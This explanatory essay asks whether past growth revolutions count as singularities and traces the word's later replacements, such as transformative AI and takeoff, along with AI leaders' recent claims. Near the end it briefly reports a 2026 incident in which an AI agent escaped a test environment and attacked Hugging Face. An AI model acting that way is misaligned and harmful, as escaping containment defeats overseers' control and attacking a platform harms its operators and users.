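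In a sequence of separate exponentials, the growth rate holds steady for a long time, jumps, and holds steady again. Each change of mode is a break, but growth does not reach infinity in a finite time unless the jumps go on forever and come ever closer together, as in the Foresight Institute's calculation.

The two accounts differ most in the middle of an era. Under Hanson's account, farming societies should have doubled about every 900 years from early on until industry began to matter. Under von Foerster's formula, the doubling time should have kept shrinking, from about 3,500 years in 5000 BC to 1,000 in the year 1 and 265 in 1500. To tell the two apart, researchers would need independent estimates every few centuries within the farming era, each accurate to well within a factor of two.

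Historical population estimates are too uncertain to decide between the two accounts. Roodman used a published scale that puts the uncertainty at 1 per cent in 2000, 25 per cent in 1700, 75 per cent in the year 1 and 100 per cent in 10,000 BCE. Johansen and Sornette's figures show population doubling once between the year 1 and about 1600, from 300 million to 600 million, which is slower than either account predicts. But if the first figure could be wrong by 75 per cent, the true number could be anywhere from 75 million to 525 million. Starting from 75 million, population would have doubled about every 530 years. Starting from 525 million, it would have taken more than 8,000 years to double. Both accounts fit within that range.

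The estimates aren't independent either. Roodman found that scholars had copied or adjusted earlier figures, which is partly why they agree. The output figures are less reliable than the population figures, because for most dates before 1500 he had to assume that income per person rose in step with population. He set it at $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier. A curve fitted to this series partly reproduces those assumptions.

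Roodman found a more specific problem with Hanson's data for the hunting era. Hanson's second data point, an estimate of half a million people, came from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the land area in that paper by its population density and got 9.65 million. When he wrote to Weiss, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error, though the mistake may be in the density rather than the total. Hanson's only other point for the era comes from genetic evidence about how many people left descendants, rather than how many were alive.

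Roodman tested whether such errors affect his end date. In one test he multiplied the oldest figures by about 2.7, and in another he divided them by the same amount, with smaller changes to later figures. The date moved only between 2043 and 2050, because it depends mostly on the recent economy. But each test shifted all the figures in the same direction, so a smooth curve would stay smooth. Uneven errors could create a false break at the start of farming or hide a real one.

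Comparing regions might help, since the Americas and Eurasia developed separately for thousands of years and would provide two histories instead of one. Roodman looked into this but judged the American series before European contact too short and uncertain to model.

The modern figures are accurate enough to be useful, and they favour a break. Growth rose faster in the nineteenth century than Roodman's curve predicted, and since 1960 it has not kept rising as the curve predicted. A jump to a new and steadier rate would explain both differences, but not the large fall in population growth, which neither account predicts. Even a well-measured break at the start of industrialisation does not show that there was another at the start of farming.

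## Should the agricultural and industrial revolutions be called singularities?

Better growth figures would not settle whether to call the agricultural and industrial revolutions singularities. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a review of the debate, lists among its open questions whether the technological singularity is unique or whether there have been others. The title of a 2011 paper by the engineer Christopher Magee and the physicist Tessaleno Devezas, *How many singularities are near and how will they disrupt human history?*, implies that there can be more than one. Hanson's usage was still current in 2025, when *The Singularity Warfare*, a paper on military technology, repeated his view that farming and industry were singularities.

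### A singularity that ended in 1918

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argued that the singularity "has happened", that it is known as the industrial revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it was over by the end of 1918. In relativity, an event's past light cone contains everything that could have affected it, so his title places the singularity among the causes of the present world.

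Shalizi, who called this a "semi-crank pet notion", went through what people expected of a future singularity and answered "Check" each time:

- Technology grows exponentially but unpredictably, so that even geniuses cannot forecast far ahead.
- Human life changes massively and disorientingly, including its ecology, mentality and social organisation.
- Age-old limits of space and time disappear.
- People embrace the fusion of humanity and machines.
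- Vast, inhuman systems process information and control people. He meant markets and bureaucracies.
- These systems keep expanding and draw in more and more of the world.

Markets and bureaucracies are the nearest thing on this list to Vinge's superhuman minds. Sullivan had treated firms as superhuman minds in 1998, but Shalizi described markets and bureaucracies as "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", although they never stop calculating. By Shalizi's description, the nineteenth century had many of the things people expect to accompany a superhuman mind, but it did not meet Vinge's defining condition because it lacked the mind itself.

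Shalizi could reply that plenty of people leave the mind out too, as Kurzweil did in his 2005 definition.

The economist DeLong (2013), whose output estimates Hanson had used, agreed with Shalizi in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, citing changes in work and daily life. Through most of history, typical people farmed, herded, spun, wove, dug and built with their hands. In the richest societies, only a small and shrinking minority still do these jobs, and most of them control machines. Others do research, teach, nurse, look after children and the old, or entertain people.

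DeLong also wrote that before 1800, an economy worked much the same way at the end of a century as at the beginning, and a historian had to cover perhaps 500 years to find any economic development worth describing. Since about 1750, he wrote, changes in how people make and use things have driven history even within a single century.

This is good evidence that industry was exceptional, but it counts against calling farming a singularity. The switch to farming took a few thousand years, so it fails if the test is a change large enough to dominate one century. Hanson avoids this problem by comparing the length of each switch with the economy's doubling time before it, which for hunting economies was far longer than a few thousand years. People who agree that a singularity has already happened may therefore disagree about whether there has been one or two.

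They may also disagree about when it ended. DeLong described a first stage from 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and a second from 1870 to 2010, which set the patterns for the future. He thought the new world was still "half-made", because only a tenth of the world's people lived in countries with incomes above $20,000 per head. By his account, 1918 fell in the middle of the change.

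The New Atlantis, which reproduced Shalizi's post, objected that if people can fail to notice a singularity, or can debate whether it happened, it cannot be the one its believers hope for. That may be true of their hopes, but people did notice industrialisation. Patrick Nielsen Hayden's post *Awaiting the owl* (2010) also reproduced Shalizi's piece and added an aphorism in which Nietzsche called the press, the machine, the railway and the telegraph "premises whose thousand-year conclusion no one has yet dared to draw". Nietzsche saw that a very large change was under way and that nobody knew where it would lead, and the later debate is about whether to call that change a singularity.

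### Comparing like with like

A commenter signing as Evan on Nielsen Hayden's post compared singularities to phase changes. A gram of ice warmed from 200 to 400 kelvin behaves one way until it melts at 273, another until it boils at 373, and a third after that. The process has two "singularities", and Evan saw no reason why human history should have only one. He thought that speech, fire, farming, money and writing would all qualify, and that industry seemed bigger only because it was more recent.

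Grouping such changes lets people compare the next one with earlier ones. *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008), a blog post about Hanson's article, pointed out that the hunting, farming and industrial revolutions affected human groups differently, and that each left some people out. History can help with questions about who gains and who loses even if machines become much cleverer than people, because there will still be owners, workers and governments when the change begins.

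However, a defender of the narrow use can also use the water comparison. Ice, water and steam contain the same molecules in different arrangements. Farming and industry likewise rearranged people but left their brains much as they were. A superhuman mind would be more like a new kind of molecule, and someone who had studied only water might badly misjudge its melting point. The two sides disagree about which similarities matter.

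### Does the wide use make the word empty?

If every large change counts as a singularity, people learn little from hearing that another one is coming. Within a day, people commenting on Nielsen Hayden's post had put the singularity in the Neolithic, in Sumer 5,000 years ago, in the Roman Empire, at Gutenberg's press, in the First World War and in the 1970s. Fabius Maximus' *Looking at technological singularities in our past & future* (2015) adds the discovery of fire. According to the online magazine Mindplex, the training organisation Singularity University has used the word for disruptions such as the replacement of film by digital photography.

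This complaint is fair when the word is used loosely, but a broad definition can still be strict. Hanson's conditions for the size and speed of a growth jump rule out digital cameras, the Roman Empire and the First World War.

A better argument for the narrow use is that Vinge's event would involve a different kind of mind. Russell Letson, another of Nielsen Hayden's readers, wrote that even farming and writing did not change the fundamentals of human nature, although they changed which traits helped people to survive. In the same discussion, the novelist Charlie Stross compared Vinge's event with life's switch from RNA to DNA and with the emergence of animals that used tools and language. He thought it belonged with these because humanity would no longer be "in the driving seat". Humans still made the decisions during the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

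Stross described Vinge's singularity as the arrival of a human-equivalent machine that can keep upgrading itself. This is closer to Good's intelligence explosion, since Vinge put superhuman intelligence first. Vinge limited his use of the word to "one particular form of progress" and its consequences. Anyone discussing his argument should use the word in that sense, but, as he acknowledged, other people don't have to.

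There is also a case for not using the word at all. *The Singularity is Nonsense* accepts that history has landmarks, such as the origins of life and photosynthesis, and that future organisms may seem incomprehensible to people alive today. But it predicts that nobody will ever look back and date the technological singularity. This is a reasonable objection to a singularity that happens on a particular day, but a weak one to a singularity that takes years, since the Industrial Revolution has no exact date either.

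### Five events and five tests

It helps to apply the main tests separately. The first four events in the table have happened, and the fifth has not.

| Event | A smarter kind of mind | A world its predecessors could not have understood | A large jump in growth | An infinity in the model | A self-improving loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human minds | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | No | In culture, but not in brains |
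| Farming | No | Unforeseen, but learnable | Yes | No | In food and population |
| Printing | No | Unforeseen, but learnable | No | No | In knowledge |
| Industry | No | Unforeseen, but learnable | Yes | No | In tools |
| Superhuman AI | Yes, by definition | Disputed | Forecast | In some models | Possible, in the mind itself |

Humans can plan, explain and argue in ways no earlier animal could. Farming, printing and industry gave people more food, books and power without creating a new kind of mind.

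In the second column, the first human minds get a "yes" because no amount of teaching would let a chimpanzee follow a human conversation. The three entries below it depend on whether people from the earlier society could have learned to live in the later one. The entry for superhuman AI is "disputed" because Vinge and Hanson disagreed about whether people could understand the result.

Farming and industry both pass the growth test on Hanson's figures. Whether the origin of human minds passes is uncertain, because he had to compare the growth of animal brains with the growth of human economies. Printing has no growth mode of its own in his series. The best argument for including it is that cheap printed books made knowledge harder to lose, so each generation could build on the one before. Eric K, another commenter on Nielsen Hayden's post, gave the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device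 with gears for astronomical calculations, as an example of knowledge that appeared long before its time and then faded.

Nordmann objected to treating the jump in growth during the industrial revolution as a jump in technology. Productivity rose sharply after about 1750, but capitalism was spreading at the same time, and an economy can grow by opening new markets and dividing labour more finely. The industrial revolution still gets a "yes" in the growth column, which covers growth from any cause. But anyone using the jump to forecast the effects of a new machine needs to know how much of it was due to technology.

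No past event meets the infinity criterion, because a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity only at its end. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber arranged history on a scale where each interval is half as long as the one before. He put the "historic singularity" at the end of this scale, around 2040. Farming comes 128 lifetimes of 80 years earlier, around 8200 BC, and industry comes much later than farming but still before the singularity.

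Schmidhuber also showed how easily a date like this can appear. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he imagined a historian in 1525 who noticed that Western printing began around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later and the Reformation followed after another 24. If the gaps kept halving, they would add up to 96 years, and history would converge in 1540. No such convergence happened, and Schmidhuber suspected that the events people consider important always seem to speed up towards their own time.

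In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Hut (2017) treated predicted infinities in physics and technology as hints that new laws will take over rather than as forecasts of real events. If he is right, an infinity in a growth model is a poor reason to call an event a singularity.

The criterion in the loop column is the easiest to meet. In *Spread of the cycles*, Lenton and Scheffer proposed that reinforcing feedback cycles drove the spread of fire use, farming, complex states and industry. These cycles often link very different things, such as fire, grass and people. A growing population can also clear more land, which provides more food and allows further growth.

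Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, explained the Industrial Revolution by assuming that people make new goods by combining or modifying old ones. This process can start slowly and then speed up because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of goods. Ten kinds of goods can be paired in 45 ways, and 100 kinds in 4,950. Most pairs will be useless, but if a small, constant share are useful, they will produce more new goods as the total grows, even if people become no cleverer.

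One of Nielsen Hayden's readers added that some advances lead to dozens of others while many lead to none, so progress should come in clumps. He suggested that farming was one clump, industry another, and computing perhaps a third.

No mind redesigned itself in any of these past loops. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly distinguished three kinds of minds. The first can imagine another kind of intelligence but cannot reproduce its own artificially. The second could build an equal but nothing substantially smarter. The third could build a smarter mind that could then do the same, and only this kind would start Good's intelligence explosion. Kelly pointed out that people assume they have this last ability. A superhuman machine might lack it too, so the table's entry is "possible".

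Strictly, no past event fits Vinge's sense of the word, because he required technology to create the greater mind, and natural selection created human minds. Without that requirement, the only past event that fits is the rise of humans, which he considered the closest analogy. Under the horizon test, all four past events qualify if it's enough that earlier people could not have foreseen what was coming. If they must also have been unable to understand it, farming, printing and industry do not qualify.

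### Could a forager have learned industrial life?

Alter S. Reiss, commenting on Nielsen Hayden's post, compared two imaginary time travellers. A Middle Palaeolithic hunter arriving in the Upper Palaeolithic would be amazed by dogs and spear-throwers, but would still find small bands moving with the seasons. A Mesolithic forager arriving among Neolithic farmers with pottery would find herds, bread, beer, armies, priests and cities. Reiss called this "a fundamentally different way of life" and a bigger shift than any before it, but he did not think it was incomprehensible, because people can be pretty bright.

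Fabius Maximus' *the next singularity will change everything* (2019) reproduces a joke by Pat Mathews that illustrates the difference. A shaman foresees a time when everyone can eat as much meat, fat and sweet food as they like, and they all get fat. In his vision, people consider this a terrible problem, so they go out of their way to eat leaves and work hard to look lean. The chief tells him he has eaten too many strange mushrooms. The chief understands the prophecy but doesn't believe it.

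The shaman's subject is easy to explain because his listener already knows about meat and getting fat. A mortgage would be harder to explain. A teacher would have to start with something familiar, such as owing a neighbour a share of the next kill, and work up through money, interest and written contracts. This might take years, but schoolchildren also take years to learn such things.

At least one adult is well known for making much of this journey. Ishi, a Yahi man from northern California, had lived largely by hunting and gathering for about fifty years when he came to the town of Oroville in 1911. He spent most of his remaining years in San Francisco, where he worked at a museum, rode the streetcars and learned some English. His people had already met settlers and used their metal and glass, so he was not completely unprepared, and one man's experience cannot show how most adults would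 have managed. But his case makes it hard to claim that industrial life was beyond a forager's understanding.

No resident of an industrial city understands all of it, so a fair standard would require a forager to understand only about as much as other residents do.

Andrew Plotkin, another of Nielsen Hayden's readers, thought instead that language, farming, writing, the Renaissance and industry had each plausibly produced a new human race, with powers and concerns that its predecessors would have found incomprehensible. He may be right about how strange these new people would have seemed, but a patient guide could have taught an outsider all of these things except language.

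Language is different. Kelly called both language and writing singularities of a sort. He retold a story about cavemen around a fire, one of whom notices that they are all talking, but his friends have no idea what he means. Kelly used the story to argue that people can see such changes only afterwards. It also shows why language belongs with the first human minds. Nobody can explain speech to creatures who have none, because the explanation would need speech, whereas anyone can explain writing aloud to a person who cannot read.

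The horizon test can be made stricter without requiring a world beyond all understanding. Science 2.0 describes a "horizon singularity" as a threshold after which further development is somehow fundamentally more unpredictable than the future usually is. That excludes share prices and the weather, which have always been hard to predict. Bruce Cohen, the first commenter on Nielsen Hayden's post, suggested that such a threshold might have come sometime in the last three centuries, when the distance people could see into the future became shorter than a human lifetime. People could then discover in old age how badly their education had prepared them.

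By Cohen's test, the industrial revolution is a strong candidate for a singularity and the agricultural revolution is a weak one, because most people who lived during the switch to farming probably died in much the same world they were born into. The test still measures a failure to foresee change, since someone whose training has become useless can go back to school.

If a machine tutor could teach ordinary people to understand a superhuman world, the second column of the last row would change to "learnable". The horizon would then no longer distinguish superhuman AI from the Industrial Revolution, but the first column still would.

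### The part of the dispute that isn't about a word

Whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions are evidence about machine intelligence does not have to depend on whether we call them singularities. If everyone agreed to call all five events "transitions", the dispute over the name would end, but people could still disagree about the evidence. Vinge reserved "singularity" for superhuman minds and still praised Hanson's economic article. Someone else could call both revolutions singularities and think they were useless for forecasting.

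How useful these revolutions are to forecasters depends on what they want to know. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) identifies three mechanisms behind the change in Vinge's 1993 essay: constantly accelerating progress, an eventual intelligence explosion and the human desire for competitive advantage. Forecasters can learn something about acceleration and competition from the Industrial Revolution, when progress also accelerated and manufacturers and states competed fiercely, but the historical record has no example of an intelligence explosion.

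Hanson's own scenario is therefore easier to compare with industry than Vinge's strong superhumanity is.

Another difficulty with Hanson's comparison, raised by the economics blog Facts and Other Stubborn Things, is that earlier societies did not value the same things as modern ones. The blog quotes John Maynard Keynes's remark that two pyramids are twice as good as one, but two railways from London to York are not. If historians count only what modern people regard as goods, they may make farming societies look poorer than they were and exaggerate the industrial jump. This matters most for income per person and would affect Hanson's figures for earlier periods much less, because they rest mainly on population.

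A reader of the blog objected that history seldom repeats itself. The blogger replied by asking where knowledge could come from except studying what has already happened. That is a good reply to anyone who would ignore the past altogether, but it doesn't settle which part of the past to study.

Vinge suggested some signs that could help to decide this as events unfolded. In his 1998 reply to Sandberg, he wrote that if his version of the singularity were really developing, the most effective research organisations would not suffer crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. Persistent technological unemployment would also begin to appear, and not just jobs moving to new sectors. During industrialisation, workers moved from farms to factories and later into the teaching, nursing and other services that DeLong describes. The Industrial Revolution will have been a fairly good guide to that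 part of the change if new kinds of work keep absorbing the people whom machines replace, but a bad one if machines take over the new work as quickly as it appears.

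## Which words replaced it, and who still says "singularity"?

Some people who disliked the confusion tried to replace the word instead of arguing over what it covered. Damien Broderick had done so by 1997, when he published *The Spike*, a book about the singularity. He chose the name because technological progress looks like a spike when graphed against time. The name has the same fault as Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", since any exponential looks like a spike on a chart that covers enough years.

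### Surges, transcendence and blind corners

In the 1998 discussion, Peter McCluskey proposed "the transcendence" or "the transcension". He thought the idea of a singularity usefully jolted people out of expecting change at a steady pace, but that the mathematical word encouraged the more apocalyptic among them to imagine a single vertical step. He wanted people to expect an S-shaped curve, which steepens and then levels off. Vinge conceded that the hint of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of "singularity". He liked "the transcendence", though he noted that people sometimes associate it with religious transformations.

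Max More wrote that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", which was more a different forecast than a different name. He thought that even a superintelligence that appeared suddenly would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so its effects on the world would be continuous. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before anyone saw much improvement in productivity. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from closer integration of people and machines, which is one of Vinge's four routes, so his surge would still include a singularity in Vinge's sense.

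In *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, Templeton complained that the term was wrong for people who understood the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else. He wanted something like "blind corner", a turn nobody can see around until they reach it, but admitted that this didn't convey acceleration. His readers suggested "technological phase change", "tipping point", "the Emergence" and "the point of anthesis" (the opening of a flower), and Yudkowsky jokingly suggested "International Talk Like a Pirate Day".

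One reader, Brian Atkins, defended the word "singularity". He thought Vinge had meant a specific event, the creation of a greater-than-human intelligence, and that people might one day look back at "the period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed". He thought Templeton wanted a name for a slower event that might never occur. Templeton told another reader that there had been "a few singularities before", so he also wanted a word that covered past changes such as the rise of language.

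None of the suggestions replaced "singularity". A reader who spoke Esperanto, and knew how hard it is to change people's language, had warned that there wasn't much time left to spread a new term if the event was as close as some said.

### How researchers gave the word up

Researchers had more success with terms for separate parts of the idea. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute called their survey of the subject "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". By then many people used "singularity" for any general acceleration of technology or the economy. Good's older phrase let Muehlhauser and Salamon discuss machines that improve machines without having to defend Kurzweil's curves.

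The Singularity Institute dropped "singularity" from its name in January 2013 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had bought the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, a month earlier, and that the institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. It chose a very general name because researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere that sounded too narrow or "partisan".

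The renaming is therefore weak evidence that the institute had tired of the concept. In its announcement, the institute did not complain that the word had too many meanings, and it said that staff and supporters had positive associations with the old name. It also kept its mission of making sure that the creation of "smarter-than-human intelligence", Vinge's defining condition for the singularity, benefits society.

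Yudkowsky complained on his personal website that the term had a much narrower meaning when the institute was founded and had since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He told readers to "forget the word" and restated the issue as technology breaking the upper limit on intelligence. On the same page, he still recommended his essay on the three singularity schools and a five-minute introduction to the singularity.

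Bostrom (2014) gave similar reasons for avoiding the word in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had gathered an almost religious aura of techno-utopianism. Most of these senses and associations were irrelevant to his argument, so he used more precise terms. In 1998, he had asked Vinge to say which claims belonged to the definition.

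Bostrom kept the economic history, however. His first chapter describes farming and industry as step changes in growth. He estimates that the economy took about a million years in early prehistory to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level, two centuries by 5000 BC, and ninety minutes today. He repeats Hanson's doubling times and calculates that another jump of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks.

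But Bostrom put little weight on the pattern, because he thought there were stronger reasons than past growth to take machine superintelligence seriously. He could therefore accept most of Hanson's description of the two revolutions without calling them singularities or basing his forecast on them. He allowed that growth charts might persuade some people, who might then find it hard to imagine an economy that doubled in weeks without minds much faster and more efficient than biological ones. That reasoning would lead from a singularity in Hanson's sense to one in Vinge's.

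According to the introductory website AISafety.info, people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, no longer use "singularity" much. They speak of a hard or soft takeoff, as Vinge did, or of "FOOM", which means nearly the same as a hard takeoff and imitates the sound of something expanding instantly.

These terms have problems too. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts a "slow takeoff", but he expects it to lead to hyperbolic growth and thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. He uses "slow" to describe only how the change begins. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies "recursive self-improvement" to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it. In that broad sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun wherever engineers use AI to help build better AI, which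 is far short of what Good described.

The website's guide mentions the unknowability of superhuman minds as one of the things "singularity" used to mean, but none of the other terms it lists has that meaning. Yudkowsky's "Vingean uncertainty" is probably the closest.

### Transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, chose the term "transformative AI" for the kind of AI that most concerned the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. These two came to mind as the most significant developments in history, and he thought AI might match them.

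He also gave a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It can do everything human scientists would need to do, without their help, to develop a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without human help and for about what people would cost.
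- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a very advanced form of surveillance or autonomous weapon.

Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implied the other. He deliberately included systems that lack many human abilities. For example, a machine that could only read papers, form hypotheses and design experiments would count if it sped up science enough. So transformative AI could arrive without a singularity in Vinge's sense.

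Karnofsky relied less on farming and industry than Hanson, who used them to forecast growth rates and dates. Karnofsky used them to indicate the size of the change he meant, and to argue that nobody should dismiss such a change as unprecedented when there had been two in about 10,000 years. Two cases are enough for that argument because he needed only to show that changes of this size happen.

| Term | What it refers to | Could farming or industry be an example? |
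|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A mind far better than human ones at almost everything | No |
| Intelligence explosion | AI designing better AI, which does the same | No |
| Hard takeoff | A sudden transition to superintelligence | No |
| Transformative AI | AI with effects at least as large as those of farming or industry | No, they set the scale |
| Growth mode | An era in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant interval | Yes, each began one |

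People can use these terms to compare AI with the two revolutions without first agreeing on whether the revolutions were singularities. But Karnofsky's definition includes no measure of a transition's size and no limit on how long it can take. The switch to farming took a few thousand years, so an equally large change that took a thousand years would presumably qualify. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four existing definitions and found them all somewhat ambiguous, although the two that mentioned the revolutions were more specific than one that referred only to radical changes.

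Readers also underestimated the size of the change Karnofsky had in mind. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser, by then writing for the organization, blamed this partly on talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

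He left out the agricultural revolution because most of it happened before recorded history. The omission matters because the two revolutions may have had different effects. Farming greatly increased the number of people, but skeletons suggest that many early farmers were less healthy than foragers. A change could therefore greatly increase population while barely improving well-being, or even reducing it.

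### What company leaders mean by it

The heads of AI companies have kept using the word. The best-known example is *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), an essay by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In the next sentence he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", so by his own account Vinge's singularity had not yet happened.

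In physics, someone who has crossed a black hole's event horizon can no longer avoid the singularity but has not yet reached it. Altman may have meant that superintelligence had become inevitable, but he did not argue for this. Later in the essay he used "singularity" for a change that happens "bit by bit". He wrote that progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". This is close to Kurzweil's accelerating change, and Altman also expected a slow "merge", apparently of people with machines.

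Fortune (2025) took Altman's event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman was more cautious. He wrote that people were using AI to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished from an AI rewriting its own code without help.

Altman also used the Industrial Revolution as a guide. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought people would find new things to do, as they had after industrialisation. Vinge expected the comparison to fail on this point, because he thought lasting technological unemployment would be a sign that his singularity was developing.

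In early 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages to one another, was "the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). He used a different measure, the share of the Sun's power that people use, which he put at "much less than a billionth". He presumably meant that there was a long way to go.

He was right about the power. The world uses about 20 trillion watts, roughly one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output. Reaching a billionth would take about 20,000 times as much energy as people use now, or more than twice all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But energy use does not show whether anyone has created a superhuman mind, and coal and steam engines also raised it a great deal.

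In May 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. The phrase implies that the singularity is still ahead. Altman went further in July, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and "This is the moment." A year earlier, he had described the singularity as happening bit by bit.

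Fortune (2026) connected the remark with an incident the week before, in which an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post that mentioned the attack. The incident was serious, but an agent can escape from a test environment without being more intelligent than people or improving its own design. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, thought it showed a gross failure of security at OpenAI rather than an emerging superintelligence.

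Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". The scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, objected that Altman's 2025 essay contradicted itself and never defined the word. He also thought that outlandish claims had become practically part of a chief executive's job. Marcus is right that Altman gives no definition. Readers can usually tell which sense Altman means, but he doesn't use the same one throughout.

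### Forethought's three explosions

Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, have divided the intelligence explosion into several kinds. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) starts with three feedback loops, each with its own delay.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new leading model |
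| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and make enough of the new chips |
| Chip production | Builds more chips and chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory |

If the software loop is powerful enough by itself, they call the result a software explosion. If AI must also improve chip technology, they call it an AI-technology explosion, and if it must also expand chip production, a full-stack explosion. They expect AI to take over software research first and chip production last.

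Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how much each round of research achieves. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of the total work done so far brings r doublings in the software's power. The next doubling of the total requires twice as much work, but there is 2^r times as much machine labour to do it. It therefore takes 2/2^r times as long as the previous doubling, which is less time if r is above 1 and more if below.

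Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for software, which would make each round about 13 per cent shorter than the last. But the range around that estimate runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and at 0.4 progress would slow, with each round taking about 50 per cent longer than the last. They put the chance of acceleration at about 50 per cent with software alone, 75 per cent with chip technology added and 90 per cent with all three loops, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

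Good's 1965 argument depended on the gains not shrinking too quickly, and r is a way to measure whether they do. These estimates show that the answer is still uncertain. Even with r above 1, Davidson and colleagues expected software to reach physical limits after improving by a factor of about ten trillion, so nothing would become infinite.

The full-stack explosion would most resemble the Industrial Revolution, since machines would dig up materials, build factories and make more machines. A software explosion could happen on existing chips and might hardly affect economic statistics at first.

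### Could anyone check that it has begun?

If "singularity" means accelerating change, the claim that it is happening bit by bit is easy to support but carries very little information. A smooth exponential curve has no starting point, so if Altman's curve is the right one, people in 1925 could have made the same claim. If the word means a finite-time singularity, the claim is false, because no population or economy has become infinite.

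The prediction horizon is harder to test. The Week quotes Bostrom as saying that people might glide over an event horizon while "everything still seems the same as before". He has the physics right, but if nobody can notice the crossing from the inside, Altman could not have noticed it either. A better test would be to record well-informed people's forecasts and see whether they become much less accurate than forecasts from earlier decades.

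In his essay, Altman predicts that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027, and that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. If he were facing Vinge's opaque wall, he would have little reason to trust these predictions. Even if they all failed, that would show only that people hadn't foreseen the future, not that they were unable to understand it.

Testing whether Vinge's defining condition has been met would require comparing machines with the best human minds. Altman wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT was "in some big sense" already more powerful than any human who had ever lived, but he was referring to its effect on hundreds of millions of users, a kind of power that many institutions also have. Riemer and Peter argue that there is "no single ladder" for people and machines to climb, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others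 that any child can do.

They may be right about the ladder, but researchers could check the condition without one by keeping a list of the mental tasks at which the best people still beat every machine. If the list became almost empty, and a single system could do nearly everything that had been on it, Vinge's singularity would have happened, whatever anyone thought about intelligence in general.

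Showing that an intelligence explosion is happening requires evidence about AI research itself. Davidson and colleagues suggest a way to date the handover of that research from people to machines. They compare how much research would speed up with 1 per cent more human researchers and with 1 per cent more AI researchers. The handover begins when adding AI has more than a tenth of the effect of adding people, and ends when it has more than nine-tenths. They call the exact fractions arbitrary, but anyone with the right data could apply them. AI companies hold most of that data, and their leaders are also the people making the claims.

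Progress could slow down again after the handover, so a second test is whether each comparable advance in ability takes less time than the one before. In 2026, Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thought AI still lacked the ability to keep learning. He compared AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

A jump in growth is the easiest kind of singularity to check for, though only after it has started. By Hanson's standard, the economy would have to double at least once every three months, and nothing like that has happened. He expected yearly doubling within three years of the first noticeable change, so if his kind of singularity has already begun, it should be visible in output figures by about the end of the decade.
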